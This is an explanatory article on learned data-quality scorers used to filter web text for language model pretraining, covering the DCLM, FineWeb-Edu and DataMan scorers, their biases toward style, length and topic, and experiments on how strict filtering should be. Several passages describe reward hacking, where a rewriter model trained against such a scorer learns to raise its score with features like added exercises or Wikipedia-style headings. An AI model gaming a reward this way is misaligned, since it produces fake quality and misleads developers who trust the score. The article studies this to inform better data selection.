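# Learned Data-Quality Scorers as Training Signals, and How They Are Gamed

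## What is a learned data-quality scorer, and what is it used for?

A learned data-quality scorer is a model that reads a text and returns a number meant to reflect how good the text is as training data for a language model. Language model developers use these scorers mostly to decide which web pages to train on. Since 2025, researchers have also used their scores as a reward when training one model to write or rewrite training text for another.

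The demand comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, across an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of Common Crawl's snapshots up to the end of 2022 and got 200 billion documents, or about 240 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than a million years to read them all.

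Much of the text in crawled web pages is junk, such as menus, cookie notices, lists of keywords and gibberish. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that training on such text can harm a model, but removing too much leaves too little to train on. Simple rules catch some of the junk. For example, Penedo and colleagues drop any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. But such rules can't tell a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a well-punctuated advertisement. Developers therefore use a quality scorer to rank documents and a quality filter to keep only the highest-ranked ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose training data was filtered this way.

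To check whether a filter worked, researchers train a model on the filtered data and test it on tasks such as answering exam questions or completing everyday stories. The result is called the data's downstream performance. In DataComp-LM (DCLM), all participants use the same training recipe and the same 53 tests, so that differences between models come from the data. Downstream performance is the usual proxy for what developers want, which is a generally useful model. Data influence is a finer-grained alternative that estimates how much training on a particular text changes a model's loss (its prediction error) on a reference task.

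### Three kinds of scorer

The kind of scorer that takes the least compute is a shallow classifier trained to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. Li and colleagues built theirs with fastText, a simple tool that relies almost entirely on which words and pairs of neighbouring words a document contains. They trained it on 400,000 examples, half of which were random web documents labelled negative. The positive half consisted of 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and 100,000 from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each forum example was a question with its top-voted answer, included only if the answer had at least five points and the thread had at least three comments.

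The score of a new document is the probability, according to this classifier, that the document belongs to the positive half. Li and colleagues keep the top 10% of documents. The probability itself means little: Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, give DCLM's cutoff as about 0.018, so a document can pass the filter although the classifier puts its chance of being a trusted example below 2%. The number works as a rank. (More exactly, an ideal classifier of this type ranks documents by how much likelier they are in the trusted set than in ordinary web text, as Nait Saada and colleagues point out.)

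The fastText classifier is crude, but it beat every other scorer in Li and colleagues' comparison. It raised the average score of 1.4-billion-parameter models on 22 core tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Asking a seven-billion-parameter language model whether each page was suitable for pretraining took far more compute and raised the average only to 28.6. The choice of trusted set greatly affected the results. In a separate comparison with seven-billion-parameter models, the instructions and Reddit answers gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia.

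Another approach trains a smaller model to imitate a large language model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues, at the company Hugging Face, used this approach to make FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Points are cumulative, and a page earns its first for some basic information on an educational topic, even with advertising mixed in. The third requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth goes to pages perfectly suited to teaching young children. Penedo and colleagues focused the prompt on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because they did not want highly technical pages to get the highest scores.

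They then fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of the ratings. The regression takes an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate, ready-made model computes to represent a page's content, and predicts a rating, which they round to a whole number. On the remaining 50,000 pages, it separated pages rated 3 or higher from the rest with an F1 score of 82%. F1 falls when a classifier misses pages it should catch or lets in pages it should not. Llama's ratings served as the correct answers, so this figure measures only agreement with Llama. Keeping only pages at 3 or above cut the parent collection, FineWeb, from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Better evidence for the scorer is that a 1.71-billion-parameter model did better when trained on these pages than on all of FineWeb. It scored 37% rather than 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and 57% rather than 46% on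 ARC, a set of school science questions.

Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on language models for phones and similar devices, gives about the same figure for running a language-model-based classifier over 15 trillion tokens. It puts fastText at under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors and no graphics hardware, which partly explains why shallow classifiers are still used. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the FineWeb-Edu recipe to German. A newer Llama model rated 500,000 pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, and each criterion has its own small regression model.

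DataMan, a small language model from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, rates documents on 13 criteria, among them coherence, topic focus, creativity, semantic density and originality, and also gives each an overall score. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived the criteria by collecting documents that were exceptionally easy or hard for a language model to predict, asking GPT-4 to explain why, and condensing the explanations. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents on the 13 criteria and overall, at a cost of $13,858, and Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce the same ratings.

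Each DataMan rating runs from 1 to 5. The overall score is a separate rating, not a sum of the other 13, and on test documents the small model gave the same overall score as GPT-4 81.3% of the time. The "accuracy" criterion covers grammar, spelling, reference and precision of expression, and none of the 13 criteria measures whether a text's claims are true. Most documents in the collection that Peng and colleagues rated scored 4 or 5, so the scale distinguishes only coarsely among higher-rated documents. In their sample ratings, a passage on gene editing gets an overall 5, while the opening of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *This Side of Paradise* and a customer's review of a sushi restaurant both get 4.

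Peng and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings agreed with human majority votes more than 95% of the time. But they checked only twenty documents, half chosen as clearly good and half as clearly bad, so the result doesn't show how well the rubric sorts the many documents in between. As with FineWeb-Edu, the training results are stronger evidence. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on documents with an overall score of 5 averaged 49.1% over ten tasks. Training on randomly chosen documents gave 44.9%, and training on documents with a score of 1 gave 38.4%.

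### Selection and generation

All of these results come from selection, where the scorer ranks texts that already exist. People wrote those texts for other readers, and the scores don't change them. If a scorer overrates keyword-stuffed pages that look like lessons, a filter built on it will let in such pages, but only those already in the crawl.

In generation, the scorer rates text written by a language model that is being trained, and the score becomes the model's reward. Often the model is a rewriter, which turns an existing web page, the source document, into new training text. The reward can be the absolute score, which is the rewrite's own score, or the score gap, which is the rewrite's score minus the source document's. Developers may add a faithfulness reward, a term that keeps the rewrite close to its source in meaning, structure or length. The blind spot matters more in this use,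 because a model that happens to find it can produce fake lessons without limit. A project can also combine the two uses, as when Yu and Xiong reward their rewriter with DataMan and filter its output with the DCLM classifier.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model isn't given a correct answer to copy. The version most relevant to rewriters is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO has the model produce several outputs for the same input and compares them with one another.

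Suppose a rewriter writes four versions of a page on bicycle repair, and the scorer gives them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.75, so training makes the versions that scored 4 and 5 more likely and the other two less likely. The training signal depends on how each version's score compares with the others, which is why, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people often run GRPO with many more samples per input than with older methods. Over thousands of pages, the features that high-scoring versions share become more common in the rewriter's output, whether or not the developers wanted them.

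### Goodhart's law

The worry about rewarding a score is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who raised it in 1975 about monetary policy. The popular form of the law is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

British league tables, for example, ranked schools partly by the share of pupils who got at least a C in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at around sixteen. Some schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between C and D, since extra help for anyone else would hardly change the figure. The figure was a proxy, an easily measured substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. It had been a fair sign of how well a school taught, but once schools had a reason to raise it directly, it could go up without much improvement in the teaching.

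A quality scorer is a proxy in the same sense. The FineWeb-Edu prompt mentions exercises with solutions as something a four-point page might include, and exercises on the open web tend to come with real teaching. A rewriter rewarded on that scorer could learn to add exercises to any text, even celebrity gossip. This would be gaming, also called reward hacking, which means raising the score through features that the scorer rewards but the goal does not require. The model does not have to intend this, because training reinforces any trick that scores above the group's mean.

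How much of this to expect depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects or trains for a high score. A common measure of this pressure is KL divergence, which describes how far one distribution of texts has moved from another. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as texts that used to be rare become common. A filter that keeps the top tenth of a pool makes each surviving document ten times as common as it was, so the divergence is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. Keeping the top hundredth gives 4.6. A rewriter has no such fixed value and can move further from its starting point as training goes on, so the standard form of GRPO includes a penalty on KL divergence to limit this.

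When a model is optimised too hard against a learned scorer, its score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures it by optimising models against a proxy reward while a second, "gold" reward model stands in for the true goal. It uses KL divergence to measure how far each model has moved from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states that because the proxy is imperfect, increasing it eventually lowers the gold reward. It therefore treats KL divergence as a budget to set in advance.

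Both works study the kind of reward models used to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model could score any output immediately. Training data has no equivalent, so finding out how much a batch of rewritten pages is worth requires training a language model on them. Li and colleagues report that this takes 26 hours on an H100 for a model of 412 million parameters, the smallest of DCLM's standard sizes, and 3,700 hours for one of seven billion.

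## What does a quality score measure?

A classifier like DCLM's estimates whether a document came from the trusted collection or the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford have made the closest study of what such a score picks out. They released it in October 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion* and presented it under its current title at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their analysis starts from a short probability argument.

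Call the trusted set HQ, for high quality, and the ordinary web text LQ, for low quality. Let pHQ(x) be the probability of drawing a document x from the trusted set, and pLQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, so the chances are even before it has read anything. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that made the best possible use of the text would return

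s(x) = pHQ(x) / (pHQ(x) + pLQ(x)).

Dividing the top and bottom by pLQ(x) gives s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = pHQ(x) / pLQ(x) is the likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more likely the document is in the trusted set than on the web. The score increases with the ratio, so both rank documents in the same order. A document can therefore get a high score by being common in the trusted set or by being rare on the web.

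Suppose the trusted set is a collection of answers to people's questions. Consider two pages, a guide to choosing a mattress and an explanation of why ice floats. The pages and the numbers of similar documents are invented.

| | Mattress guide | Ice explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar documents per 10,000 in the trusted set | 60 | 20 |
| Similar documents per 10,000 on the web | 120 | 5 |
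| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 | 4 |
| Score | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The trusted set contains three times as many mattress guides as ice explanations, but the ice page gets a much higher score because the web has so few pages like it. The formula does not depend on whether either page is correct or well written.

The formula also shows that a page can pass with little resemblance to the trusted set. DCLM's cutoff of about 0.018 corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1 to 55, so if the classifier were ideal, a page that just passed would be of a kind 55 times as common on the ordinary web as in the trusted set. It passes because nine tenths of the web scores even lower.

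### Better test results, worse predictions of the trusted text

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common assumption among developers that a filter works by finding web pages that resemble the trusted set. If it does, a model trained on the filtered pages should get better at predicting the trusted text. They trained models of 350 million parameters on parts of RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They built a separate classifier from each of five trusted sets, including OpenOrca (three million documents generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), KnowledgePile (a million scientific blog posts and papers) and the questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. For each classifier, they varied the fraction of web pages they kept, always keeping enough text to train each model without repeating a page.

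Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter got stricter. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself, the models' loss on that set first fell and then rose, and the lowest point often came at a loose setting. When the trusted set was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

This loss can be read as a distance. If a model were large enough to reproduce the distribution of its training data exactly, its loss on the trusted set would be

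H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ filtered data).

The first term is the entropy of the trusted text, which measures how unpredictable that text is and which no filter can change. The second is the KL divergence between the trusted text and the filtered pages. If the loss rises under a stricter filter, the filter has therefore moved the training data away from the text that the classifier learned to recognise. This interpretation is only approximate, because models of 350 million parameters fall well short of fitting their training data perfectly.

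*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split between prediction and test results in one-billion-parameter models trained on 29 billion tokens each. Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu scorer raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2%, but it also raised perplexity on held-out text from 12.1 to 14.7. Perplexity measures prediction error, so a higher figure is worse.

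### Implicit filtering

Nait Saada and colleagues explain the paradox by noting that the filter in effect filters the trusted set too. In the invented example, the trusted set also contains many mattress guides. A strict cutoff removes all the mattress guides from the web data, so a model trained on the remaining pages predicts the trusted set's guides badly, though it gets better at predicting the ice explanations.

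A filter keeps the web pages whose ratio r(x) is at least some threshold τ, in the proportions in which they occur on the web. The density of the filtered data is therefore pLQ(x) / Z for the pages it keeps and zero for all others, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Since pLQ(x) = pHQ(x) / r(x), this density equals w(x) · pHQ(x), where w(x) is proportional to 1 / r(x) for the kept pages and zero for the rest. So the filtered data follows the distribution of the trusted set, except that pages below τ are removed and the rest are reweighted in proportion to 1 / r(x).

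The distortion unexpectedly favours documents that only just clear the threshold, because their weight, 1 / r(x), is the largest. If the threshold is 0.5, both kinds of page pass, and the filtered data contains 24 mattress guides for every ice explanation, compared with three in the trusted set. If the threshold is slightly higher, none of the guides pass. The benefit of filtering must then come from the cut, since among the pages that pass, the weighting favours those that look most like the ordinary web.

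To test the explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by score and measured each model's loss on each group. As the filter tightened, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Averaging the losses across all ten groups produces the curve that falls and then rises.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that losing part of a trusted set can help because some trusted documents resemble ordinary web text. So much of the web is noise that these documents are likely to be the weaker ones. As evidence, they trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the top tenth of KnowledgePile and, separately, on the same number of tokens from the whole set. Only the top tenth improved the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy. But the high-scoring documents' embeddings were also closer to those of ARC-Easy's questions,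 so we can't tell from this experiment whether the top tenth is better text or just more like a school science test.

If a filter drops the less useful part of a trusted set, filtered web pages might be better training data than the trusted set. Researchers can seldom check this, because most trusted sets are too small to train a model on. Nait Saada and colleagues report that filtered pages can produce the better model even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. They call this striking, given how much effort and money has recently been spent on enlarging high-quality collections.

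### Copying the trusted set instead

Importance sampling does imitate a trusted set. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) estimates the same likelihood ratio from counts of words and word pairs, but uses it as a sampling weight rather than as a filter's cutoff. A page with a ratio of 4 is eight times as likely to enter the training data as a page with a ratio of 0.5. In the example, this turns the web's 120 mattress guides and 5 ice explanations into 60 and 20, the same proportions as in the trusted set.

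Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) do this with groups of similar texts in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*. They cluster web text by its embeddings, measure the share of the trusted set in each cluster, and draw web text from the clusters in those proportions. Nait Saada and colleagues compared this method with a quality filter. Importance sampling gave models a lower loss on the trusted set, as expected. It also gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy when ARC-Easy's own questions were the trusted set. When OpenOrca was the trusted set, the filter gave higher accuracy, even though the pages it selected resembled OpenOrca less.

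So close imitation of the trusted set helps when that set is also the test. The earlier results only partly fit this. Xie and colleagues ran eight classification tasks on scientific papers, news and reviews, using each task's own text as the target. Importance sampling averaged 83.8, against 82.9 for a filter like GPT-3's, which adds random noise to its threshold. Simply keeping the top-scoring documents got 83.7, so most of the advantage disappeared when the noise was removed. They also found a gain of 2 to 2.5 points on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, with Wikipedia and books as the target, which goes against the OpenOrca result. But they drew their text from the Pile, which its makers had already filtered with a similar classifier, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be why a second filter did no better than random choice.

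### Data-conditioning

The word "quality" suggests something more general than usefulness for a particular test. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition that needs neither a trusted set nor a benchmark, which they call data-conditioning. One dataset is better data-conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. With a "clean" and a "dirty" dataset, the condition is

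L(model trained on clean, dirty) ≤ L(model trained on dirty, dirty),

where L is the loss of the model named first on the dataset named second. Both models use the same training method and see the same number of examples.

With a perfect training method and plenty of data, training on the dirty dataset would always find the model that predicts dirty data best, so training on the clean dataset could never do better. Real training is imperfect, and some data makes it easier. Training on clean data may therefore produce a better model of dirty data, just as someone who has to read bad handwriting may do better to learn the alphabet from print first.

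Nait Saada and colleagues first tested the definition on text whose quality they controlled. They made several versions of RedPajama-V2, randomly shuffling the tokens in a different share of the documents each time, so that more shuffling meant lower quality. They then trained a model on each version and measured its loss on all the others. Models trained on less shuffled text mostly predicted the more shuffled versions better than models trained on those versions did. Models trained on the unshuffled version were the exception, presumably because training only on unshuffled text leaves a model very bad at predicting shuffled text. The pattern was much the same for models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although the effect shrank as the amount of training data grew.

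Nait Saada and colleagues then sorted web pages into bands by the score of the OpenOrca classifier, and the clean ordering disappeared. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% of pages better than models trained on those pages did, as one would hope. But they also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may contain more varied text, and conclude that the score mostly reflects style and subject. Training on text that reads like short answers to questions prepares a model poorly for predicting match reports, even if the answers are well written.

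This test is hard for a classifier to pass, though. Shuffling leaves the mix of subjects unchanged, so the shuffled versions differ only in noise, whereas the score bands also differ in subject. A scorer that judged care and accuracy perfectly within each subject could still fail if it scored science above sport. Developers also have little need for a model that predicts the worst third of the web well.

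Nait Saada and colleagues find that filtering reliably improves results on benchmark tasks. They attribute this to the removal of bad text, which is why the paper's current title includes "removing noise". They advise developers to treat a score as a way to fit training data to the tests they care about, not as a universal measure of quality. In their comparison, no trusted set gave the best results on every task.

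### How much of the score is subject matter?

Wettig and colleagues measured how much of the FineWeb-Edu scorer's benefit comes from the topics and formats it selects. They used small classifiers to assign each web page one of 24 topics, such as health or history, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They then worked out the mix of topics and formats that the scorer selects, and drew pages at random in that mix without otherwise using the scores. A model trained on these pages got 84% of the scorer's average gain. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting certain kinds of page, and choosing the higher-scoring pages of each kind added little.

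The same experiment with DCLM's fastText classifier recovered only 35% of the gain, so much more of that classifier's benefit comes from choosing among pages of the same topic and format. This is a little surprising for such a crude tool, and it means that the score must depend on more than a page's subject.

A scorer's preference for some subjects can hurt performance on tests that draw on others. On HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenes, a model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection scored 56.0%, while one trained on unfiltered pages scored 57.5%. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix of topics for HellaSwag, they got more pages on home, hobbies, fashion and beauty. For MMLU, an academic exam, they got far more on science and technology. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu separately within each topic and format, in proportions tuned to both tests, raised the nine-task average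 from 54.2% to 56.2%.

### Length and tone

A text's subject has at least some connection with what it can teach, but scores also depend on features with much less connection, such as length. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier built from OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web documents, had learned to score shorter documents higher. This bias disappeared when the researchers matched the web examples to OpenOrca's lengths, and the classifier built from KnowledgePile did not have it.

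An older filter had the opposite bias. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, with Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as the trusted text, and ran it on 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. With topic held constant, doubling the length of a piece raised its score by about 9 percentage points, and using the first or second person lowered it by about 5. Topic had a larger effect, with pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Newspapers at schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher, though each of these effects was modest on its own.

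Gururangan and colleagues then compared the scores with other judgements of quality. They found no significant difference between the scores of 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Examiners' marks for essays from an English proficiency exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the filter's scores. The essay question mattered far more. The filter gave high scores to essays on whether advertisements exaggerate and low scores to essays on whether to travel in a group, which invite personal stories.

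A length bias can also come from arithmetic alone. The importance-sampling score of Xie and colleagues adds up the logarithm of a ratio for every word and word pair in a document. On web text these logarithms are negative on average, so longer documents usually have lower totals. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that selection by this total favours short documents. Layout may also matter. The DCLM classifier ranks benchmark questions highly, and *Gaperon* (2025) links such rankings to rewarding a question-and-answer format.

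### Wikipedia style

These biases are correlations across different documents, in which length and tone are tied to many other features. A cleaner test changes a document's style but not its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran this test on 100,000 random FineWeb pages in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu scorer and two Nvidia scorers that work similarly.

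All three scorers gave the rewrites higher scores. The mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on the other two. A shift of this size can decide whether a page near the cutoff of 3 gets in. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz state in their abstract that the new style reverses FineWeb-Edu's decision for about 7% of pages. Their detailed results give 6% for that scorer and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia scorers, counting pages that had originally scored 2 or lower. Scores also rose in each of the 26 subject areas they examined separately.

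One example is a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The original is chatty and in the first person, and FineWeb-Edu scores it 0.52. The rewrite has a heading about the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and refers to the reviewer as "a user". It contains the same facts about steeping times and chocolate chips but scores 2.76, which rounds to 3 and so passes the filter. Rewriting a blog post that invited readers to answer a haiku raised its score from -0.04 to 1.79. A classroom exercise on binary code, which was already educational, scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after.

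The scorer's designers intended some of this increase. The FineWeb-Edu prompt penalises disorganised and incoherent writing and awards its fourth point partly for a clear and consistent style, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher. The tidier page may also be better training data. Other researchers have rewritten weak web text in the style of Wikipedia to improve it, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any models on their rewrites to test whether they were better. But the prompt awards its third point to pages that introduce key concepts from school curricula, and adding a heading to the tea review adds no such concepts.

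The fault lies partly with the language model whose ratings the scorer imitates. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students rating each page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose from pages whose scores changed most with the new style. Where there is a gap, imitating Llama more accurately would not close it, because the scorer learns from Llama's higher ratings.

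## Does stricter filtering keep improving the data?

A developer who uses a quality filter has to decide how much text to keep. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that stricter filtering improved the data up to a point and then made it worse. The strictest filter would always give the best data if scores tracked quality perfectly and good text never ran out. The view that quality filters are subject to Goodhart's law goes back to this experiment, done at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models.

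Gao copied GPT-3's filtering method, using a fastText classifier that distinguishes ordinary Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages Reddit users had linked to. For each document, the filter draws a random number τ from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and keeps the document if τ is greater than 1 − score, so there is no fixed cutoff. The parameter α sets how rare large numbers are. With the version of the distribution that starts at zero, the chance of keeping a document is (2 − score)^(−α).

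The filter keeps a document that scores 0.2 only if τ is above 0.8, which happens 56% of the time when α is 1 but less than 1% of the time when α is 8. The table gives the chances for this document and for one that scores 0.9, along with the share of all documents that Gao's filter discarded.

| α | Chance of keeping a document scoring 0.2 | Chance of keeping a document scoring 0.9 | Share of documents discarded |
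| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 91% | 41% |
| 2 | 31% | 83% | 64% |
| 4 | 10% | 68% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.9% | 47% | 93% |

Gao filtered the crawl at six values of α, each time processing enough of it to collect 40 GB of text, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset. All the models trained for the same number of steps. As the filter discarded more, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell.

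Several tasks showed no clear trend, because the models did little better than chance or the results were too noisy. On most of the others, performance rose and then fell as the filter got stricter, but the peak came at different points. For example, the best setting for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, differed from the best one for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of passages from novels. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, dropped much more suddenly. The strictest filter tested was almost never the best, and GPT-3's filter was stricter still, discarding about 98.7% of its documents. The error bars reflect only the number of test questions, not how much results vary between training runs.

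Gao speculated that a strict filter increasingly selects documents with features that the classifier scores highly, whether or not the documents are good.

### Three reasons for a decline

Stricter filtering can harm a model in at least three ways. Suppose a scorer favours pages that read like school lessons, and a developer tightens the cutoff from the top 50% of web pages to the top 1%.

A strict filter may keep a keyword-stuffed imitation of a lesson and drop a good short story because the scorer misjudges quality. The data may also lose variety, even if every remaining page is excellent. A model trained on ten thousand explanations of photosynthesis gains little from another, and its data may not include a single conversation. Finally, the top 1% of pages may be too little text for the training run, so the model trains on the same pages repeatedly and begins to memorise them. A better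 scorer would fix only the misjudgement. Restoring variety requires a different mix of pages, and avoiding repetition requires more text.

Gao's training sets were all the same size, which rules out repetition as the main cause but doesn't show whether the filter misjudged quality or removed too much variety. Gao's second experiment is relevant to both explanations because it tested whether the filter was removing particular kinds of text. Gao trained another fastText classifier to distinguish BookCorpus2, a collection of books, from OpenWebText. Gao reasoned that if the filter favoured good writing in general, tightening it should raise the share of book-like text, because junk doesn't resemble books.

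The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts in PubMed began to disappear even earlier. Both falls came at looser settings than the drops in accuracy on LAMBADA and PubMedQA, the tests closest to these kinds of text. This suggests that the score's errors are systematic and not just random. But the book-like measure is partly circular because its classifier compares books with OpenWebText, so any filter that selects pages resembling OpenWebText will tend to lower the share.

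### Strict filtering without repetition

Nait Saada and colleagues also excluded repetition, and their results look better for strict filters. The gains on ARC-Easy mostly continued up to the strictest settings for four of their five classifiers. The fifth, built from openwebmath, a collection of mathematical web pages, did worse at the strictest settings. They suggest that it was selecting overly specialised documents, which would reduce variety.

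In another experiment, the OpenOrca classifier selected the top 20% of web pages, and those pages then served as the trusted set for a second classifier. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, while one trained on the first classifier's top 20% reached 50.1%.

The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement with Gao. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their tighter filters selected pages closer to common benchmarks. Gao's average included tests based on novels and biomedical papers, and a filter can lower scores on those tests by removing the text they depend on.

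There is also some evidence from a broader set of tests that a second, much stricter cut can help. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, started from DCLM-Baseline, the 3.8 trillion tokens that the DCLM filter had already selected, and cut it to 138 billion. They ranked each document by its fastText score and by how many copies of it the collection contained, and used the worse of the two ranks. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the top documents averaged 46.1 on DCLM's 22 core tasks, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the same size. Selecting on the number of copies alone gave 41.7, below the random sample.

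Filtering for too narrow a target can make a model worse even at a moderate cutoff. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) scored web pages by their similarity to example questions from benchmarks and kept the top 10%. When they targeted all ten of their main benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% on them, compared with 56.0% for a model trained on unfiltered pages. When they targeted only HellaSwag, with the same cutoff, the model did better on HellaSwag, but its average across the ten fell to 54.1%, below that of the model trained on unfiltered pages.

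None of these experiments fully separates the effect of misjudgement from the effect of lost variety. Wettig and colleagues came closer by filtering within each topic and format, which keeps the mix of pages fixed, but they compared different mixes rather than different cutoffs.

### Larger models and looser filters

Mizrahi and colleagues also tested whether the best cutoff changes as models grow. They trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of Nemotron-CC, a large web dataset, or on all of it. They measured each run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. This is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. No run repeated any data.

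The smallest runs did best with the top 3%. The best share grew to 10% at around 10²² operations and 30% beyond 10²³. Mizrahi and colleagues summarise the trend as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is the compute. By this formula, a run with ten thousand times the compute should keep ten times as large a share of the text. They interpret the trend as a sign that larger models can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. Repetition can't explain it, because there was none.

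Their largest runs in this comparison used only 6 × 10²¹ operations, about enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation to runs more than fifteen times larger. When they held model size fixed and trained for longer, the best share grew much more slowly. A developer who wants to train a small model on a lot of text should therefore not rely on the formula.

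Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They attribute the disagreement to Mizrahi and colleagues' extrapolation, but their own runs may have been too small to show the trend. The largest model they list has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 120 billion tokens, using about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that scale, Mizrahi and colleagues also found that strict filtering was best or close to it.

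### The price of repetition

In practice, good text runs out, and a stricter filter then means more repetition. Fang and colleagues measured the effect of repetition with the filter held fixed. They trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each from DCLM-Baseline, varying how much of that text was distinct. One model trained on 252 billion different tokens, while another made ten passes over a tenth as many. They also varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorising. The table gives the average score on DCLM's core tasks.

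| Passes through the data | Default weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Ten passes lowered the score by about six points with the default setting, but higher weight decay recovered more than half of that drop. With that adjustment, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave a better model than one pass through RefinedWeb, the ten-times-larger collection it was filtered from. In this range, the benefit of filtering outweighed the harm from repetition. *Repetition over Diversity* reports the same for German. With a fixed training budget, models of up to one billion parameters did better on repeated passes through strictly filtered pages than on a wider range of pages.

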